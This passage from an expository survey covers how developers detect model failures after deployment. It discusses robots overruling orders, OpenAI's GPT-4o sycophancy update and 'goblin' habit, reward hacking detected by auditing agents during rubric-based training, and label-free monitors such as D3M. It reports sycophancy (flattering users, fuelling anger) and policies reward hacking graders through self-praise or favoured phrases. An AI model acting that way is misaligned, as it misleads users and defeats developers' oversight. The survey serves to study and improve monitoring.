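| | Restart the dynamics model | 171 | 441 |
| | Discard old experience | 323 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | Keep all experience | 172 | 173 |
| | Restart the dynamics model | 183 | 440 |
| | Discard old experience | 278 | 467 |

Discarding old experience gave the fastest recovery. Discarding triggered by the detector still beat keeping all experience by 203 points in the later period after gravity doubled. But even the best response restored only about half of the roughly 900 points the walker had earned before the change.

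When gravity rose by 50% instead of doubling, the ranking reversed. An agent that kept all its experience recovered to about 900, while one that discarded its old experience reached only about 716, because much of that experience was still valid. Responding to every alarm in the same way will therefore sometimes make things worse. Yang suggests using the size of the CUSUM total to decide how much to forget, but did not test this.

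### A key that stops working

An agent can also store its world model as explicit rules, which makes it easier to see what has failed. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built such an agent around a language model whose weights never change. Each rule predicts the observable result of an action under a certain condition. A rule may guide the agent's behaviour in later episodes only after it has held in at least two episodes and for at least two sets of objects. If the agent finds a counterexample, it narrows the rule or stops using it.

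One of their tests uses MiniGrid, a simple simulated world of rooms and objects. The agent has 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue one works for the first 20 of 40 episodes and the green one for the last 20, and the agent isn't told about the switch. Two versions of the task add further obstacles. In one, the agent can lift the box only after closing the door behind it and putting down the key.

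| Version of the task | EvoBelief before / after the switch | Same agent without learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 83% / 78% | 48% / 50% |
| Box lifts only with door shut and hands empty | 62% / 95% | 0% / 0% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 78% / 82% | 2% / 0% |

The success rates before the switch include the episodes in which the agent was learning the rules from scratch. This is probably why success rates could rise after the switch, since most of those rules still held.

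In one run that Wang and colleagues trace in detail, the rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22 and the agent withdrew it, so the detection delay was two episodes. The agent lifted the box again in episode 24 and confirmed a rule about the green key in episode 26.

False alarms are harder to count. Over six runs with one hidden switch each, the agent retired 845 versions of rules. Many rules fail because they are too broad to begin with. In episode 5 of the same run, for example, the agent dropped a rule about the blue key that ignored whether the door was already open. A developer who treated each retired rule as a sign that the world had changed would get far too many alarms.

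### Random outcomes and untried actions

A prediction can be wrong even when the model is correct. Suppose a dropped ball is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or to the right. Predicting the midpoint minimises the worst-case error, but that prediction is always wrong by a metre. Retraining cannot reduce this error, so a monitor that measures only the size of errors may keep raising alarms about a correct model.

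A threshold based on normal operation allows for constant randomness, but not for randomness that varies with the situation. When a delivery robot moves from a smooth floor onto gravel, its errors grow even if its model correctly predicts that the wheels will slip by unpredictable amounts. A threshold high enough for gravel may miss a real fault on the smooth floor. To fix this, the model can predict a range of outcomes, and the agent can compare the error with the width of that range. The e-processes in the previous section go further and test the predicted probabilities themselves.

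Rules have the same problem. In MiniGrid the right key always works, so a failure is strong evidence against the rule. If the right key opened a lock only 90% of the time, an agent that withdrew rules after two failures would have a 61% chance of withdrawing the correct rule within 20 attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random environments call for statistical tests instead of failure counts.

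Self-testing also misses errors about actions the agent doesn't take, since it never sees their results. A robot may need its emergency brake only once a year, so an error in its predictions about emergency braking can go unnoticed until an emergency.

EvoBelief deals with this by running experiments when the result could change its next decision. In the two harder versions of the task, it succeeded in 79% of episodes with experiments and in 0.4% without them. The experiments take steps that the agent could have used for the task, and in the physical world some would be expensive or irreversible. For those, Wang and colleagues propose risk limits or human approval.

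### Orders that no preference can explain

An agent can test its model of a person by asking whether the model could explain what the person does. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot describes each possible action a by a list of features φ(a), such as its speed, and assumes that the person values the action at

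θ · φ(a),

the sum of the features multiplied by the person's weights θ. The robot doesn't know these weights. It assumes that people usually order actions they value highly but sometimes make mistakes, estimates θ from the orders so far, and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

If its model is right, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it can correct people's mistakes. But if the model's features leave out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more often than it should and may do worse than an obedient one. It therefore needs a way to check whether its features are adequate before it overrules anyone.

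Milli and colleagues' test uses maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the weights that make the observed orders most probable. When the robot fits the weights to a single order, those weights should make that order the best action, since there are no other orders to fit. This fails only if no weights could make the order best. Suppose speed is the only feature and the options are slow, medium and fast. A positive weight makes fast the best option and a negative weight makes slow the best, so no weight makes medium the single best option. A person who orders medium probably cares about something the model leaves out.

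The test has four steps:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether they make the order the best action.
3. It computes the agreement, which is the share of the ten orders that pass this check.
4. If the agreement is below 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it begins to act on its estimate from all the orders so far.

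With ε = 0.05, the robot stays obedient if even one order in ten is unexplained. In simulations, this rule improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not hurt the performance of robots with all the right features.

Ten orders are not many, though. If the model can't explain 20% of a person's orders, there is still an 11% chance that the first ten contain none of them. If it can't explain 5%, the chance is 60%. The robot also runs the test only once, so it won't detect later changes in what the person wants.

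The test becomes weaker as the robot's model includes more features. In the simulations, each order was a choice among ten actions. With one feature, only the two actions at the extremes can be best. With nine or more features that vary independently, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so the agreement is always 100%, whatever the person cares about. The simulated people cared about ten features, so a robot whose model lacked only one of them would always pass.

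Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few, because extra features make the robot more obedient and don't prevent it from eventually learning the right weights. But extra features make it harder for the test to detect a missing feature.

### A confidence parameter for explanations of people

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, replaced the pass-or-fail check with a degree of confidence. Their robot arm learns how to carry a cup from people who guide it by hand. It assigns a cost θ · Φ(x) to each path x, where Φ(x) lists features of the path, such as its distance from a laptop, and θ gives their weights. It assumes that a person demonstrates path x with probability

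P(x | θ, β) = e^(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ e^(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over all the paths x′ that the robot considers. If β is zero, the person picks a path at random. If β is large, the person almost always picks the path with the lowest cost. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with the weights, by the usual Bayesian update:

new probability of (θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old probability of (θ, β).

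Suppose the robot considers four paths and two possible goals: avoiding the laptop and staying close to the table. Path A is best for the laptop goal and path B for the table goal. Under each goal, the best path has a cost of 0 and the other three have a cost of 1. For simplicity, β is either 0 or 3, and all four combinations of goal and β are equally likely at first.

If the person demonstrates path A, the laptop goal with β = 3 gives that path a probability of 87%. Random choice (β = 0) gives it 25%, and the table goal with β = 3 gives it 4%. The robot concludes that the person probably wants to protect the laptop. If the person demonstrates path D, which is best for neither goal, both goals with β = 3 give it 4%, while random choice gives it 25%. The probability that β is zero then rises from 50% to 85%. When the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every goal, the robot can stop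 and ask for clarification.

The researchers asked 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to a table while it held a cup. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the features, the robot had low confidence in every goal.

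When the person was in a different position, however, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. An agent fails to notice that its model lacks a goal whenever another goal in the model would lead to the same behaviour.

### The user study with physical corrections

People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. Bobu and colleagues needed a faster estimate of β for this. They compare the person's push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features in the same way:

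β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much the robot assumes people dislike effort. Pushing a cup straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so β̂ is high. A twist that turns the cup upright and happens to lower it is an inefficient way to do this, so β̂ is low. The lower β̂ is, the less the robot changes its weights in response to a push.

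Twelve people tested this method against one that always assumes high confidence. They corrected either the cup's height above the table or its angle. The two methods performed about equally well in the half of the tasks where the robot's features included the one people were correcting. In the other half, the robot ended significantly closer to the desired path with the new method. People also reported that the robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it.

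However, they saw no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. If the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, it can't learn to hold the cup upright. The low confidence only stopped it from learning the wrong thing about height.

The method also needed human data before the study began. The researchers told 12 other people exactly what to correct, then used their pushes to learn which values of β̂ indicate a missing feature. A robot with new features or different users might need another set of pushes.

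### When a familiar goal splits

An agent can predict the world perfectly and explain everything people have asked of it, yet its goal can still be unclear in a new situation. Suppose people train a robot to pick ripe apples in an orchard where every ripe apple is both red and soft. A new variety stays green when it ripens. "Pick red apples" and "pick soft apples" both fit all the training examples, but they conflict for the new variety. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this problem model splintering. A goal that was clear in an old, coarse description of the world has several reasonable meanings in a new or more detailed one.

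The sign of the split is that two versions of the goal that agreed on past cases now recommend different actions. Prediction error may not reveal it, because the robot's world model may correctly predict the colour and softness of every apple. An agent can use the disagreement to decide when to be cautious or ask a person, so it doesn't have to be cautious all the time.

Deciding which versions of the goal to compare is difficult. "Pick red apples, except the one on the far tree" also fits the training examples, and if such versions count, there will be disagreement about every new apple. The agent therefore has to compare only natural versions, but there is no agreed measure of naturalness. The agent must also represent the feature that matters. A robot with no sensor for softness can't detect that redness and softness no longer occur together. Asking people doesn't always help, because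 they may not have decided what they want in the new situation.

### Flexible models and wrong models of behaviour

A model can lack the person's real goal and still explain their behaviour fairly well, which Bobu and colleagues call perhaps their biggest limitation. This happens more often with more flexible models. Their robot had three features and chose among 19 sets of weights, whereas a reward model for a chatbot has millions or billions of parameters and can fit almost any single vote. Bobu and colleagues expect that with enough varied data, no wrong goal will explain all of the behaviour, though some wrong goal may still explain each piece by itself.

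An agent that tests its own reward model needs many observations from different situations. This weakens the case for self-testing, since an agent that needs hundreds of votes to detect that its model no longer fits loses much of its speed advantage over a developer with audit labels. This speed advantage is greatest for world models, where the agent observes a new outcome at every step.

Bobu and colleagues say their method can't tell whether confidence fell because of a missing goal or a wrong model of how people act. In one of their experiments, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. According to the robot's model, the best way was to lower the cup at once and then move it just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. The right goal was in the model, but a single demonstration often left the robot unsure of it. Combining all 12 demonstrations fixed the problem.

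The running example contains the same ambiguity. A confidence parameter that multiplied the reward model's score leads would fall to about 0.45, the same slope that recalibration finds, whether users cared about something the reward model does not capture or many of them clicked without reading. The developer would need a better reward model in the first case and better data in the second. To tell the two apart, the developer could show some users the same pair again with the order reversed. People who click carelessly will often contradict themselves, while people with a preference the model misses will tend to repeat their choice.

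The two robot studies also differ on what to do when the model can't explain a person's input. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot keep obeying. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working together with a person stop and ask, but that an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. Part of the difference comes from the type of input, because a robot can carry out an order without understanding it, but to learn from a push it has to work out what the push implies for the rest of the movement. It makes sense not to learn from a correction the model can't explain, but carrying on as before is harder to defend, because the person may be pushing the arm away from a danger that the model leaves out.

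## Watching behaviour and user reports instead of model fit

Some developers monitor a released system by watching what it does and how people react, without first testing whether a reward model's predictions are right. For example, when someone pushes a robot arm, the push shows that they want the robot to behave differently, even if the robot's model can't explain it.

One argument for watching behaviour and user reports is that nobody can choose a test quantity for a fault they haven't imagined. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures are "unknown unknowns", which arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A second argument is that a reward model can fit well, predicting approval correctly, when approval is the wrong target. The harm then shows only in the system's answers. In two incidents at OpenAI,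 people noticed that something was wrong while the main metrics looked fine.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, when GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI updated the model every few months, combining many small changes to its training each time. During training, a weighted mix of reward signals scored the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

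The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, published in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

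Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

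A New York Times article, which ran in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds detail from employees. Users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the unmodified update for up to three days, and the old version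 was fully back about five days after the rollout began.

### Which checks could have caught the flattery

OpenAI did not report how the checks in earlier sections would have performed, so the results given here are inferences. Comparing the new reward signal's forecasts with users' ratings would probably have revealed no problem, because users tend to rate agreeable answers highly and the A/B test confirmed that they liked this model. A calibration curve or an e-process based on the same ratings would have missed the problem for the same reason. Waiting for return visits wouldn't have helped either, since users came back more often.

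A predictive check could have caught the fault if it had measured how often the model agreed with false claims, using labels from people who checked the facts. Suppose the old version endorsed users' false claims 10% of the time and the new one 20%. By the earlier formula for audit labels, about 120 graded conversations would have given a 90% chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI could have collected them during the A/B test, but only if someone had chosen to measure sycophancy.

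The reward itself could have given an even earlier warning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training changes the share of answers that agree with a false claim. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, the best policy under the penalised objective described earlier agrees with probability

p′ = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

Here r is the reward, β is the penalty weight, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one and the starting policy agrees 20% of the time, training raises agreement to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 0.5. If the starting policy never agrees with the claim, the trained policy won't either.

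To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and his co-authors generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it for each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When they sampled several ordinary answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those questions and fell on the others.

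This test needs prompts with known answers and access to the reward, but no user votes. For the April update, OpenAI would have had to run it on the combined reward. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections one point above agreement, and two changes each shift the scores 0.6 points towards agreement. With either change alone, corrections still lead by 0.4 points, but with both, agreement leads by 0.2, so testing each change separately would miss the problem. The test would also have covered only part of the fault, because there is no known answer to whether a chatbot should encourage someone's anger.

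OpenAI later developed a way to test a new model on realistic conversations before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take the beginnings of past conversations, have the candidate model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehaviour. In a study of GPT-5.4, they examined categories of behaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent after release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Such a simulation might have exposed the sycophancy, provided the graders didn't like it as much as users did.

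### The goblins

The second fault was far less harmful but took much longer to trace. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear evidence to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff examined its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. At the time, OpenAI didn't find these numbers especially alarming.

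Goblin mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the increase concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional playful style. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was told to be nerdy. But as creature words became more common under that instruction, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers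 as training examples helped the habit spread.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause. That model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex.

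### Which checks could have caught the goblins

Human votes on pairs of answers might well have missed the fault, though this too is an inference from OpenAI's account. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The habit becomes annoying through repetition, which someone comparing two answers doesn't see.

Counting words would have detected the change, and it needs no labels. Suppose one response in 10,000 mentioned goblins before the launch. A million responses from before the launch would then contain about 100 mentions, and a million from after it about 275. That gap is nine standard errors, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 different words. Many other words would also show significant changes for harmless reasons, such as a news event, so somebody would have to review the list.

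But OpenAI already had the goblin count in November. It did not know the cause, and the comparison that eventually revealed the cause required only stored training answers and their rewards. If the Nerdy reward already favoured creatures in November, running that comparison then would have identified the problem several months earlier, perhaps in time to keep it out of GPT-5.5.

The case also shows why checking the reward isn't enough. A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, where the faulty reward had never applied. A developer who checked only the rewards used for ordinary conversations might have found no fault in them. Counting words in the released model's answers would have revealed the increase regardless of its cause.

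### Finding unknown failures in users' reactions

Sheahan's method, which OpenAI described in January 2026, starts from users' reactions to look for a wider range of failures than a word count, which finds repeated phrases but not bad advice. Language models read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether a mistake by ChatGPT caused the change, and group the problems they find by theme. OpenAI uses the users' mood only to choose which conversations to examine, not as a training target.

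In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. The fault came to light only when the user reported that all the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer of further help, each harmless on its own but tiresome when repeated, until the user told it to stop.

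The judges also identified known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for. On a test set with expert labels, more capable judges were better at finding real problems and rating their severity. GPT-5 did better than the older o3 and o1, and Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, wasn't good enough for the job. OpenAI would therefore have had much weaker judges for detecting sycophancy in April 2025.

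Conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They are a good place to look for violations, but most may still be elsewhere. If 10% of conversations deteriorate and violations are twice as common in those as in the rest, they contain only 18% of all violations. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for help with messages begging another person for money, possibly as part of a scam. The judges examined the conversation only because the messages happened to make the user seem distressed. The person being asked for money, who stood to lose most, wasn't part of the conversation and couldn't complain.

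### Auditing checkpoints during training

Developers can also examine a policy's behaviour before any user sees it, by reading the answers it produces during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent can do this. In rubric-based training, a language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. The policy may overoptimise this grade by exploiting the grader's biases, which researchers call reward hacking.

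Real graders have many biases, so nobody knows exactly when a policy began exploiting any one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to each run by giving the policy a bonus of 0.5, on top of its normal grade, whenever its answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They tried four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. They counted exploitation as starting at the training step when the bonus had noticeably inflated the rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

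The auditing agent could see the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed which feature the policy was exploiting, measured how often that feature appeared, and narrowed down when the increase began. A monitor that was cheaper to run read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. The table shows each one's estimate of the step at which the increase began.

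| Dataset and favoured feature | Reference | Agent | Fixed-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 86 | missed |
| HealthBench, friendly closing phrases | 68 | 75 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |

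The agent found all six hacks for about five cents per run. Its largest error was on the three-part format, which spread so gradually that the reference step could fall anywhere between 301 and 443, depending on the thresholds. Because all six runs contained a hack, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a sound run.

The agent was less reliable at identifying what the policy was exploiting. On the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, it labelled the problem "length inflation", although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". A developer who relied on that label might penalise long answers and leave the real bias in place.

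Wang and colleagues also describe a failure from an exploratory run with a different language model, which they did not count in their results. The agent recognised that the policy was using certain words to exploit the grader on the VerInstruct run, but it put the start at step 631 instead of 116. It had compared only the first and last checkpoints, so it reported when the exploit was obvious rather than when it began. A developer who restored the checkpoint just before step 631 would have kept a policy that had been reward hacking for more than 500 steps. Repeatedly halving the interval would have found the right region in about ten checks, provided the words became steadily more common.

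Some developers now run such audits routinely. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days during training, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. One check is for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means the policy has found a fixed answer that earns partial credit. The auditors confirm every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of training attempts and that the developers set the reward for those attempts to zero. The 2% figure excludes any hacks the auditors missed.

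### Faults that people like

Users report only what they notice and dislike, which is the main objection to relying on their reactions. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. A monitor that looks for complaints and corrections would catch the remaining 12%.

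In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to object within the chat, which explains some of this silence. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But those conversations ended with the model's answer, so the test couldn't show how users would have reacted.

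Faults that please people are harder to detect, because the user's reaction suggests that nothing is wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by agreeing that strangers were persecuting them. Users who rated such conversations gave them a thumbs-up more often than average, and the same was true when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of regret after acting on Claude's advice or sending a message it had written. User reports can therefore reveal harms that people come to recognise, but users who don't realise they have been misled tend to rate the conversation favourably.

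In experiments, too, people often preferred sycophantic chatbots. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful. But more sycophancy doesn't always increase approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary chatbot had a higher average satisfaction score (4.41) than both an "objective" one (3.76) and two versions designed to be sycophantic.

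The GPT-4o incident supports both sides. Users in the A/B test liked the update, but OpenAI decided to withdraw it within days of the full release, partly because of feedback and usage. An average rating can hide a minority who strongly object, and a larger release gives more of them a chance to speak up. According to the New York Times article, reprinted in The Star (2025), there was an earlier sign in March 2025, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails weren't complaints, so a monitor that searches for worsening moods would have missed these users.

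To find such cases, a developer has to examine a random sample of conversations, including those that ended happily, and grade them on something other than the user's approval. The sample must be large, because Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, a sample of 400 would have a 67% chance of containing no such case, and the developer would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one.

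Language models can read that many cheaply, but they may also favour pleasing answers, as people do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

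## Can a failure be detected before fresh human labels arrive?

Having people grade a random sample of conversations can reveal even faults that users like, but it takes time and money. A developer who releases a new policy on Monday may have no human labels until the following week, while the prompts, answers and scores are logged within seconds. Researchers disagree about whether those logs are enough to detect a failure. The question matters most for reward models, because a world model's predictions can be checked against the next observation without human labels.

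In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue that labels are often too scarce or expensive to wait for, and that a model that predicts distant events may have none. They want a monitor that needs only unlabelled inputs and raises no alarm when the inputs change but the model still works. They contrast this with a sequential test by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, which needs the true labels, either immediately or after a delay.

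The opposing argument is that a monitor without outcome data can detect novelty but not error. Suppose that in the running example, people preferred the reward model's top-scoring answer 80% of the time at release. Their tastes then change, and they prefer the same answers to the same prompts only 65% of the time. The prompts, answers and scores haven't changed, so no method that uses only these can detect the fault. Novelty also occurs without error, such as when users bring new topics that the model handles well.

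No algorithm can overcome the first of these problems. It is less clear how many real faults come with a visible change in the inputs or answers, and how well a monitor can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

### Models that agree on old data and disagree on new data

Several models often fit the same training data equally well, which is called underspecification. Suppose the more accurate answer in the training comparisons was usually also the longer one. A reward model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length would then make nearly the same predictions. Once a policy learns to pad its answers, their predictions diverge, and the developer can measure this divergence without new human labels.

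Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far reward models diverge in this way. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each of the five on the same task data with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on new comparisons similar to the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

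Given 16 candidate summaries or chatbot answers from a policy, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different ones first more than half the time. Other models gave the top-ranked candidate a lower score than the model that chose it, and models from other pretraining runs scored it lowest. Reinforcement learning then increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

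### How D3M turns disagreement into an alarm

Nguyen and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one.
2. Take a random batch of held-out data and ignore its labels. Draw many alternative sets of predictions from the classifier, and record the largest share of the batch on which any set differs from the classifier's main predictions.
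3. Repeat the second step many times to learn how large this share gets when nothing has changed.
4. Compute the same figure for a batch from deployment, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded figures.

The method treats a shift as harmful if another model fits the training data about as well as the deployed model but disagrees with it more often on the new data than on the old. If all such models agree about a new topic, the method raises no alarm. An alarm can also be false, because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, only one of them is wrong, and it may not be the deployed one.

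Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that searches through every model with a low training error. The proofs assume yes-or-no labels and a labelling rule that never changes, so they don't cover the change in taste described above. Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level only by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. A large enough batch will probably reveal a harmful shift if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data. Otherwise, the chance of detection is only on the order of the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. Training a more accurate classifier makes this detection failure less likely.

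They also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted which patients would die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and tested it on data from each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures with other age groups, performance fell clearly and every method detected the drop. D3M's advantage on these records was therefore its lower rate of false alarms.

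### Why models can agree and all be wrong

Averaging reward models' scores should help if the models make different mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it does. They used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with the starting policy's summaries. Picks made with a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models raised the win rate to 87.3% when the models came from one pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs.

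The policies still learned to exploit errors that the reward models shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected chatbot answers were lists. After reinforcement learning on the average of five reward models, roughly 50% of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy began leaving out numbers.

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. Model m's error on an answer can be written as b + eₘ, where b is common to all the models and eₘ is specific to model m. The difference between two models' errors is then eₘ − eₙ, which doesn't include b. If b has a standard deviation of 1 point and each eₘ has a standard deviation of 0.2, two models will typically differ by about 0.3 points while both are off by about 1. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the individual part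 to 0.09 but doesn't change b. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on such an ensemble converges to the one that best fits the shared bias.

Sharing a pretraining run makes b larger. A language model learns most of how it represents text during pretraining, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of comparisons mainly changes how it uses those representations. If one internal feature responds to both clear structure and bullet points, every reward model fine-tuned from that run inherits a feature that doesn't separate the two. Using different pretraining runs helps, but the models are still trained on text from the same source and on the same human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to be uncertain about close calls and too confident about inputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the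 same wrong direction.

This is a problem for D3M too, because its alternative predictions all use the same network up to the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the predictions too similar, and they add randomness to spread them out. But randomness doesn't provide a different representation of the text, so a version of D3M for reward models would probably miss an error like the preference for lists. Counting lists would have caught that error without labels, but Eisenstein and colleagues chose that measure after looking at the policy's answers.

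### Distance from familiar answers

A monitor can also measure how far a new answer lies from familiar ones, which doesn't require any models to disagree. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The Mahalanobis distance compares a new representation s with the average μ of familiar ones:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

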